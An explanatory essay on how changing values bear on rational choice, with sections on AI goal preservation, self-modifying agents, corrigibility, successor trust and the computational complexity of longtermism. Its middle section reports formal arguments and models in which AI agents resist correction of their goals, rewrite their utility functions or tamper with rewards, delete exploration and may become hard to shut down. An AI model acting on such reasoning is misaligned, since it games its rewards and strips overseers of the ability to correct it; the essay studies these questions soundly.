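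It is also unclear whether the wishes of past selves should count. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise and to study, so that she could support herself while she played. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. Now she has offers from a band and from a university. Her past selves' work earned her the university place, but they wanted it to support a life in music. Pettigrew thinks she may give their wishes some weight, just as a student may go to university partly because her late grandmother made sacrifices for her education and hoped she would go.

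Pettigrew is more doubtful about another common example, a lifelong atheist who becomes terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. He suspects that people who feel the man shouldn't send for one think fear is tempting him to act against values he still holds, and aren't giving weight to values he has lost. If a woman converts after days of standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and then has a fatal accident on the way home, few people would object to her asking for a priest.

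### Putting two selves on one scale

As in the three-period case, the result of averaging depends on how the two selves' utility scales compare. We can measure a single self's utilities with gambles. For example, we can assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. If the person thinks a third outcome is exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of the best and a 30 percent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so measuring each self this way doesn't put the two selves on a common scale.

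One remedy is to require every self to give 0 to its worst outcome and 1 to its best. If the two careers are the only outcomes, the present self scores adventure 1 and quiet 0, the later self does the opposite, and the careers tie when both selves have equal weight. But suppose the later self thinks of a third career, which it would score at −5 on the original scale. Adventure is now halfway between the later self's worst and best outcomes, so its score from that self rises from 0 to 0.5, and adventure wins with an average of 0.75 to 0.5. The later self has lost influence by imagining a bad outcome that nobody has offered.

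The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining oneself in their place, with their tastes. The woman would ask whether she would rather be her present self with one career or her later self with another. This may be impossible in the cases that matter most, because her later self will be hard for her to imagine.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences in value. Suppose the young woman scores another career at 5, so moving from it to the adventurous one would gain her 5 points. If she can later judge that the quiet career has since gained exactly that much value for her, its score must have risen from 4 to 9. One more judgement of this kind, about how much value the adventurous career has lost, fixes the rest of the later scale. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons. But the comparisons depend on remembering how strongly one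 used to feel, and when the woman chooses a career, she has to predict what they will be.

### Choices that change the chooser

In the example of the two careers, the woman's tastes change whatever she does. Often the choice itself causes the change. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now gives conservation work 5 and police work 3, because the police would leave her little freedom. But police training would teach her to value conformity, and she would then give police work 10. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same and both selves give it 5. If α is her present self's weight, she should join the police when

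3α + 10(1 − α) > 5,

which is true if α is below 5/7.

With equal weights, Aneri should take a job that she now likes less because taking it will make her like it. Applied without limit, this reasoning would favour acquiring whatever values are easiest to satisfy. If a treatment would make a person perfectly content to count blades of grass, they could justify refusing it only by giving enough weight to their present self.

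A person can also expect to regret either choice. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and will prefer being married if they don't. If they married, for example, they might score married life 6 and single life 8, and if they stayed single, they might score single life 5 and married life 7. Whichever life they lead, the other is better by the preferences they have in it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist points out that such preferences give no stable standard of what is better for a person.

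Bykvist's solution is to consider only how a person would feel about each life while leading it. That means comparing the 6 with the 5, so the person should marry, even though they will then wish they hadn't. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’*, agrees with this solution in its broadest form. The solution still requires a common scale, since the two scores come from selves with different preferences.

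Being glad of a choice afterwards does not always mean it was a good one. Pettigrew's most difficult case is Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child rather than the different one she would have conceived later. Most people would still think she should wait.

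The same problem affects a common test for nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices. A nudge passes if people approve of it afterwards. In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew discusses an objection from the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who note that a nudge may pass just because it changed the person's values.

Paul raised a more basic difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach you something you could not have learned otherwise, and some change what you care about. Becoming a parent can do both. Paul argues that you can't know beforehand what it will be like for you, so you have no proper basis for assigning it a utility. She suggests deciding instead by whether you want to discover what that life is like and who you would become.

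One reply is to treat your future utility as an unknown fact and estimate it from other people's experience. If 70 percent of people like you would give parenthood 8 and the rest 2, its expected score is 6.2, which you can compare with your score for remaining childless. Paul objects that someone who decides this way lets statistics about strangers override their own point of view. But people rely on such evidence about medical treatments without seeming to lose control of their lives. Her objection is stronger when the treatment would change what they want, as in Aneri's case, because the figures measure only how satisfied people are after the change.

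The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that this picture of a single leap leaves out how people usually acquire new values. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student doesn't yet value the music as she hopes to, and may have to promise herself chocolate for staying awake. But she already dimly sees that there is something to appreciate, and she knows that her present reasons are inadequate. Callard argues that she is acting rationally on a reason that she doesn't yet fully grasp. On this account, the student gradually brings about the change in her values herself.

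Pettigrew's character Giang could be such a person. He values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity, and he expects that spending time with his friend Gail would help. His present values already favour the change, so he doesn't have to betray them. The Russian, by contrast, dreads what he may become. Callard's account works best if there is something to be right about, as the student believes there is in music, because a person could work just as patiently at learning to love gambling.

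### Would an endless life be worth having?

The longer an agent lives, the more its values can change. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would not be worth living, whether or not a person's values changed. The title refers to a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whose father gave her an elixir of life. She is 342 years old but has stayed at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has grown bored and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

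Williams's argument starts from the desires that give a person a reason to go on living, which he called categorical. A wish to finish a novel or raise a child is categorical, whereas a wish for dinner is usually only a wish to eat if one is still alive. He thought an endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it were really oneself, and if the life were suitably related to the aims that make one want to survive.

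Williams argued that if my character stays fixed, only so many things can happen to a person like me and matter to me. Given enough time, they will all have happened, and I will run out of categorical desires. If my character keeps changing, I may avoid boredom, but the person in the distant future may care nothing for what I wanted to live for. I would then have little more reason to look forward to that life than to a stranger's.

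Fischer (1994), in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, replies that only some pleasures wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can may never want to do it again. But people return to music, good food, sex and prayer throughout their lives, and these needn't become dull if they are suitably spaced and mixed. An endless life may include long periods of boredom, but so do many ordinary lives that are well worth living. People also expect their characters to change a great deal between twenty and eighty, and they still want to reach eighty. Fischer thinks that whether such a change is bad depends on how it comes about, and that one resulting from experience and reflection is no worse in a long life than in a short one.

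The strength of this reply depends on how much a person's values change. Suppose a person keeps 90 percent of their values from each century to the next. After a thousand years, about 35 percent of the original values remain, and after five thousand, about half a percent. Each century's self has good reason to want to reach the next, yet the first self shares almost none of its values with the last. If wanting to live on requires only a reason to reach the next stage, this person meets the requirement. If one's present aims must still matter at every later stage, the person does not meet it, but someone who changes quickly might also fail to meet it by living to eighty.

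A. G. Gorman notes that critics often accuse Williams of holding immortal lives to a stricter standard than mortal ones, and interprets his argument in a way that avoids this charge. But Gorman thinks the argument establishes only a weaker conclusion, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Tsuruta, in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered*, is more optimistic and concludes that an immortal life can be desirable.

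Gorman's warning is strongest if the life cannot end. Čapek's heroine could stop taking the elixir, and someone with that choice risks much less by starting, because they can stop when they no longer have anything to live for. This limits the danger of endless boredom, but not the danger of a change in values. The later self who decides whether to continue may, like the middle-aged Russian, be content and no longer care about anything the first self wanted a long life for.

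## Would an agent that can rewrite its own goals keep them?

The young Russian needed a legal document and his wife's promise to restrain the man he might become. An agent that could edit its own goals could instead prevent them from changing. It could also give itself new goals that are easier to satisfy. Which it would do depends mainly on whether it judges the future by its current goals or by the goals it will have then.

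### Why keep a goal?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it, so it has a reason to keep the goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If the robot switched from ten games of chess a day to five each of chess and checkers, its new self would be content. But the robot has to decide before the change, when it values only chess, and by that standard it would lose half of what it values.

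Omohundro calls goal preservation a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, because it suggests an urge that one feels and sometimes overcomes. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) treats goal preservation as one case of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different final goals (those wanted for their own sake) have reason to pursue some of the same means. The argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to subgoals, so the chess robot should readily change which opening it studies.

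Bostrom thinks that for a software agent, keeping its goals may matter more than surviving. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy has the same goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions to the idea that an agent would keep its goals. A chess robot that would otherwise be scrapped should agree to play checkers too, because five games of chess a day are better than none. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. Bostrom lists four reasons why an agent might change its final goals on purpose.

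- Signalling: if others can inspect the agent's goals, it may get better deals by adopting the final goal of honouring its commitments.
- Other agents' preferences: others may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- Preferences about its own goals: it may want to become, for example, an agent that is moved by compassion.
- Storage costs: part of its utility function may take up a lot of memory and be very unlikely ever to affect a decision.

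In each of these cases, the agent judges the change by its present goals and approves of it, so these exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals follow from the same reasoning as the rule.

People often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests this is often because they don't know exactly what their values are, so when their values seem to change, they may be learning what they already valued. He accepts that some changes are real, such as those people expect when they decide to have a child.

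### Three agents and a chess program

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have from the next step on. Its utility function at step t is uₜ, and hₖ is everything that has happened up to and including step k. Each utility function gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future scores geometrically with factor γ.

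The model has three kinds of agent, which calculate the value of a choice at step t in different ways.

- Hedonistic: E_same[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ·uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- Ignorant: E_same[uₜ(hₜ) + γ·uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]
- Realistic: E_new[uₜ(hₜ) + γ·uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

E_same is the expected value if the agent's present policy keeps choosing its actions, and E_new is the expected value if the rewritten agent chooses them. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two always use their present one. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a rewritten agent will act differently.

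In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. The agent's utility at each step is the latest reward. It then finds a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

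Suppose γ is 0.9, good play earns an average reward of 0.8 per move, and careless play earns 0.1. After the change, the agent has no reason to play well. The three agents value their options as follows.

| Agent | Keeping its goal | Typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keeps its goal |

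The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. No policy can score higher, so Everitt and colleagues' first theorem is that always choosing a utility function that gives this score is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Afterwards, the agent only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, it becomes what they call a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to exist in this state and may be hard to stop. It might instead not mind being shut down, and they leave open which would happen.

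The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing well whatever it types, so the command doesn't affect its calculation. The second theorem is that such an agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may do so by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has also changed its future policy, and an ignorant rover would not count that change as a drawback.

The realistic agent sees that it would earn 0.8 for the present move and then only 0.1 for each later one. These rewards are worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.7, so the agent leaves the bug alone.

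The third theorem generalises this. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then whatever policies it later adopts, its actions will be as good by its original utility function as those the first policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent is considering a new policy that would act worse than the old one after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so adopting the new policy would lower its expected score, and an agent that chooses optimally won't adopt it. The same argument applies at every later step.

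A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to make the same choices with a faster program. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That result gives little protection, because it also holds for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues later proved that no optimal policy of a realistic agent makes a harmful change.

### What the theorem takes for granted

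Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well when measured by their original goals, because an agent that correctly predicts the effects of its actions and judges them by a given utility function will score well on that function. Their more useful finding is that an agent that lacks even one of these features may destroy its own goals.

The third theorem also relies on geometric discounting, because a realistic agent whose plans are inconsistent has a reason to rewrite itself. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-period case, the first self could make the second give the last two rewards the same relative weights as it does. It could then go on and be sure of the patient stream without needing anyone to restrain it. After this change, the agent would meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for keeping its plans. A hyperbolic discounter that wants its present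 wishes to prevail would therefore change how it discounts.

Keeping the same utility function doesn't prevent cheating, either. The chess agent values the reward it receives, so it could alter the chess program to give a reward of 1 after every move. It would then fully satisfy its unchanged utility function without winning a game. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem.

They also list three drawbacks of building realistic agents. One is that an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Another is that an agent may remove its own tendency to explore. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn how the world works, so its designers might make it act at random one time in twenty. But each random action lowers the score it expects, so it has a reason to delete that part of its program.

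One problem remains if the designers start the agent with a rough utility function and plan to improve it as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent judges the later versions by the rough one and will want to stop learning. Suppose people want either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and the agent's first utility function gives 0.5 to serving either drink. If the agent asks, it will adopt a better utility function and serve the right drink, but its current function still gives that only 0.5, the same as serving tea without asking, so any effort it puts into asking is wasted. If its goal were instead to serve whichever drink people want, asking would raise its expected score from 0.5 to 1. This second agent learns a fact and keeps the same goal throughout, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will want to stop learning.

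*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out formal conditions for goals that accept correction. Such a goal must give the agent no incentive to preserve it. But the agent might then seek to be changed, as the hedonistic agent does, so the paper also defines a test for this. The test caps the value that the goal assigns to a situation in which someone has changed it at the value it would assign if it had stayed the same. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal rewards tampering. For example, one action might be worth 5 with no change of goal, while another is worth 7 if it leads to a change but would be worth only 4 without one. The agent prefers the second action until the cap lowers its value to 4, so it wanted the change itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* also requires that any agents the goal gives a reason to create accept correction too. Otherwise an agent could give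 its old goal to a machine that resists correction, then accept correction itself.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want their conclusion about goal preservation to cover agents with almost any goal, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never does this by dropping a goal. While the agent has the goal, it hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal.

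Southan and colleagues give an example, simplified here, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day she does something else. They conclude that she was not instrumentally irrational at any time, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it when she neglected the wall on the second.

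One critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses, so the button is as necessary as the paint. This objection relies only on the modest principle, described by Ferrero (2012) in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, that someone who intends an end and believes a certain means is necessary ought to intend the means. The principle covers what a person intends and believes at one time. Ferrero finds it less obvious that rationality also constrains how attitudes at different times fit together, but the objection to Marian doesn't depend on that.

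Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of means one will need later. If Marian threw away the rest of the paint and still wanted a blue wall the next day, she would have failed herself. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because dropping a goal never causes an agent to fail at a goal it still has. The critic answers that failing does not make someone irrational, since people with excellent plans may fail through bad luck. Marian's mistake, on this view, is neglecting a necessary means on day 1, whatever she wants on day 2.

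Another example shows what they disagree about. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. If we count every time she turns down cake as a failure, dropping the goal leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none. If we count only the times she turns down cake while she has the goal, neither choice leads to any failures. Southan defends the second count on the grounds that the goal Ronya fails to meet on Tuesday is no longer hers.

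We can write the choice between present and later standards as a choice between two sums. Let sₖ be the state of the world at step k. An agent deciding at step 0 could maximise the expected value of

u₀(s₀) + u₀(s₁) + u₀(s₂) + …

or of

u₀(s₀) + u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + …

An agent that uses the first sum will usually preserve its goals, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. One that uses the second, like their hedonistic agent, will want goals that are easy to satisfy. Southan and colleagues claim only that a goal an agent has dropped can no longer count against it. They don't claim that the agent gains anything by changing its goals, so they need not have the second kind of agent in mind, as critics have suggested they must.

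This is hard to reconcile with the way goals normally guide people. If a dropped goal can't count against Marian, she could just as well drop it on the first morning, when she sees how heavy the ladder is. Some philosophers accept something like this, holding that means-rationality requires a person either to take the means or to give up the end, without favouring either. But on day 1 Marian wants a blue wall, and giving up won't produce one. Similarly, someone who opposes murder would refuse a pill that made them want to kill, even if they would feel no guilt afterwards. Southan answers such cases by saying that a person who believes killing is wrong may have a moral reason to refuse. The convergence argument can't rely on moral reasons, because Bostrom means it to cover agents without moral beliefs.

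Sergio Tenenbaum's work suggests another way to criticise Marian. Andreou (2023) discusses his idea that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If he is right, we could accept everything Southan and colleagues conclude about each moment and still think Marian was irrational over the two days.

Even if Southan and colleagues are right, agents might still preserve their goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually gives an agent a better chance of achieving it, and that it can be rational to keep the goal for that reason. They deny only that rationality requires this. Bostrom's thesis is about what agents are likely to do, and an agent that maximises the first sum will tend to protect its goals whether or not rationality requires it to. The tests of goal drift in language models don't show which sum those models come closer to maximising, because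 drifting away from a goal is different from choosing to replace it.

Keeping a goal is also useful only if the future self has to act to achieve it. If Marian wants a blue wall and hires a reliable painter on day 1, she can forget about the wall that night and it will still get painted blue.

### If we knew nothing about an agent's desires

The effect of dropping a goal depends on the situation, so we might ask how often an agent would choose to keep its desires if we knew nothing about them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws her desires at random. Her desires assign a number to each possible outcome. The draw is unbiased because every outcome has the same expected number, each number is as likely to be above its expected value by a given amount as below it, and learning one number gives no information about the others.

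In any single choice between two options, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. A bias appears when one choice leads to another. In Gallow's example, Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes her desires, she will certainly choose a.

Suppose an agent cares only about which prize she gets, a or b. If she now prefers a, she will get it whether she keeps her desires or changes them, so she is indifferent. If she prefers b, she will keep her desires, so she has no reason to change them in either case.

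Sia might also care about whether her desires change. She then has to compare three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. She will keep her desires unless the third is the best. Gallow shows that the chance of her keeping them is more than 50 percent. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is two thirds. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be ten in eleven. If Sia keeps her desires, her later self will choose according to her present tastes, whereas if she changes them, she has to accept whatever the new self picks. Gallow's result therefore assumes that she judges the later choice by her present desires, the assumption disputed in Marian's case.

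The bias does not hold in every situation. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing left makes her want only to press right, and pressing right makes her want only to press left. If she always pressed right, she would keep her goal forever but never achieve it. If she presses left, she will alternate, and half of her presses will be on the left, so the best way to achieve her goal is to change it.

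Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible of the tendencies Bostrom lists, and finds no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. But he has no way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so he can't say how often she would preserve her desires overall. He also grants that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have desires drawn at random. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions arguments like Bostrom's more generally. These arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that they are undermined by the existing accounts, such as the view that promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved.

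### Trusting a successor

An agent that wants to preserve its goals must also be able to tell whether a change would preserve them. Everitt and colleagues' agents know exactly what each rewrite will do. A real agent would have to work this out, perhaps for a successor more intelligent than itself. Researchers call the desired result tiling because each agent builds another like itself, in a pattern that can repeat forever. *Tiling agents*, an online reference page, asks how the original agent can trust that all these later agents will have similar goals.

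Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that agents that rely on proof face a difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms.

1. The agent knows that its successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, it must conclude that every such action really is safe.
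3. So it needs to prove, from T, that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs just because both use the same axioms. The theorem applies to any set of axioms T strong enough for basic arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T already proves P. The agent can therefore vouch for a successor's action only if it can prove for itself that the action is safe. It would have to do all of its successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

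The problem is clear when P is the false statement that 1 = 2. Suppose T proved the statement "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2". Since T also proves that 1 is not 2, T would prove that it never proves 1 = 2. T would then have proved its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed no consistent set of axioms of this kind can do.

The agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀. But the axioms get weaker with each rewrite, so an agent that starts 100 levels above T₀ can approve a chain of only 100 successors. If it rewrites itself every day, the chain ends in a little over three months. An immortal agent would need a chain that never ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought they had only partly solved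 the underlying problem.

An agent might manage without proof and compare expected utilities instead. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about agents that follow a version of updateless decision theory. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers rewriting itself to the best of its other actions:

E(u | it rewrites itself) ≤ the highest E(u | it takes some other action).

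The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities are coherent and that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real agent is logically omniscient, and one that was could predict everything its successor would do.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces this assumption with learning. Under some further conditions, any apparent advantage of rewriting shrinks towards zero on average as the agent learns. This guarantee is weaker, because the average can go to zero even if the agent still makes occasional mistakes, and a single bad rewrite may be permanent. One version of the result also requires the agent to explore its environment, but exploration is one of the habits that Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to remove.

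Existing programs that rewrite themselves usually rely on tests to judge their edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code. The usual method favours edits that raise the agent's score on a software engineering benchmark, on the assumption that a better programmer will also produce better successors. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. The score is even weaker evidence that the edited agent has kept its goals, because an agent with different goals might write code just as well.

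## Can the long-run consequences of an action be computed?

In many models, no algorithm can compute the long-run consequences of an action exactly, and in many others, every known algorithm takes far too long. Critics have used these facts to argue against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. The strength of their arguments depends on how the agent values later rewards, and an agent that discounts geometrically avoids the most serious difficulty.

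An agent may also lack the facts that any algorithm would need. That would be a problem even with unlimited computing power, so it is a separate objection.

### Slow algorithms

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to show why some problems take so long to compute. Some ingredients taste good alone but bad together, so to be sure of finding the best salad, a person may have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second, and each further ingredient doubles the time. Taking every ingredient that tastes good by itself is much quicker, since 1,000 ingredients need only 1,000 decisions, but it may combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple.

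Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most experts think none exists, but this question, known as P versus NP, was still open in December 2026.

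In 2022, the philosopher David Kinney argued that longtermism may be unable to guide action, because finding out which disasters are possible is NP-hard. He represents a person's theory of the world as a belief network, a set of statements connected by arrows. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of truth and falsehood among the statements that point to it. For example, an arrow might lead from "there is a drought" to "the harvest fails", with a 0.6 chance that the harvest fails in a drought and a 0.1 chance otherwise. If the chance of a drought is 0.2, the chance of a failed harvest is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

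Networks with many crossing arrows can be much harder. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given statement in a belief network has any chance of being true. His proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches and a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 41 is on". We represent each switch by a coin toss, add a statement for each condition, and link these statements in a chain that ends with "all the conditions hold". The last statement has a positive probability exactly when some setting of the switches solves the puzzle. It is quick to check a proposed setting, but there are about 10³⁰ possible settings, and no known algorithm is fast for every such puzzle.

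Kinney's argument has three premises.

1. If a disaster is possible, there is some amount of harm so large that we should take costly steps against it.
2. If a disaster is impossible, no amount of harm would justify such steps.
3. There may be no fast algorithm that can tell, for every theory of the world and every terrible event, whether the theory allows the event to happen.

So there may be no fast algorithm for deciding in every case whether to act. Kinney thinks a general principle guides action only if we can efficiently work out what it recommends in any given case, so he concludes that longtermism may not guide action.

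A longtermist could avoid Cooper's exact question by giving every event some positive probability, but would then have to decide whether each disaster is probable enough to justify a precaution, which is also NP-hard. Suppose that no disaster would destroy more than a million units of value and that every precaution uses up at least one. Precautions are then worthwhile only against disasters with a probability above one in a million. To show that checking such a threshold is NP-hard, we can add to the puzzle an independent event with a probability of exactly one in a million. The probability that either this event happens or all the puzzle's conditions hold is above one in a million exactly if the puzzle has a solution.

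Perhaps an estimate would be enough. A computer can run through the network many times, choosing each statement's truth value at random from its table, and count how often the disaster happens. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the precision. In Kinney's example, if a margin of error of 0.05 takes a minute, a margin of 0.025 takes four minutes and a margin of 0.0001 takes about 174 days. Even that margin is a hundred times too wide to detect a risk of one in a million. But the runs are independent, so 250,000 computers could do the 174 days of work in a minute.

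Estimation is harder when it must account for observations. To find the chance of a disaster given what we have already seen, this method must discard every run that does not match the observations, which is nearly all of them if the observations were improbable. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that, on standard assumptions, no fast method of estimation works for every network with observations. They later found a fast method for networks without extreme probabilities.

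### What a worst case shows

Kinney accepts that his argument fails if P equals NP. His evidence that they differ is a survey of experts, which he admits is somewhat awkward because he distrusts expert opinion about the probability of disasters.

If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that no algorithm is fast for every network, but particular networks may still be easy, especially those with few arrows. In a chain of 1,000 statements, each influencing only the next, finding the probability of the last one takes about 1,000 small sums like the one for the harvest.

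One critic of Kinney points out that forecasters must already be using networks that are easy to compute with, because they do arrive at probabilities. If so, the question is whether these simple models predict well, and complexity theory has no bearing on that. Kinney replies that the probabilities people state may conflict with their other beliefs, and that we don't know which networks to use because science has few well-supported models of things larger than particles and smaller than planets. He makes exceptions for climate change, where good data support models that are practical to compute with, and for nuclear war. But he is then sorting risks by how much evidence supports the models rather than by how long the calculations take, and a model that is quick to compute with can have no evidence behind it.

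The argument also applies to acts with short-term aims. Kinney recommends that people concentrate on helping those in danger now, and mentions the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pool. We can be confident of saving the child, but the child may have descendants, and the rescue will affect the far future in other ways. If the right act is the one with the best total consequences, deciding whether to save the child requires the same calculation as deciding whether to prevent a distant disaster. Kinney could base the duty to rescue on something other than total consequences, but that would be a moral disagreement with longtermism, which theorems about algorithms can't settle.

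Moral rules can also be hard to follow computationally. To obey a rule against any act that might kill someone, a person must know whether a death has a positive probability, and Cooper proved that this question is NP-hard. Stenseke surveyed problems from three traditions in ethics, which judge acts by their outcomes, by rules, or by the character of the person acting. Most of these problems are intractable, for reasons that include the number of possible plans, the difficulty of predicting other people's strategies and the amount of experience that learning requires. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. If slow computation counts against longtermism, it therefore counts against most other ethical theories too, at least when they require perfect compliance.

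### Planning with hidden facts

An agent that knew every probability would still have to find a good policy. Researchers often model its situation as a Markov decision process. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. If the agent can see the state, it doesn't need to remember the past, because the state contains everything relevant. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, note that fast algorithms can then find the best policy, whether the agent acts for a fixed number of steps or forever.

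In a *partially observable* process, the agent sees only clues about the state. A dam keeper, for example, may see damp on the wall but not the cracks inside it. The best action can then depend on everything the keeper has done and seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. Such problems include all those whose solutions can be checked quickly.

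Even a decent policy can be hard to compute. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) prove that, unless P equals PSPACE, no fast algorithm can guarantee even 1 percent of the best achievable reward in every problem with a limited number of steps. But they stress that fast algorithms may still do well on many of the problems people face in practice.

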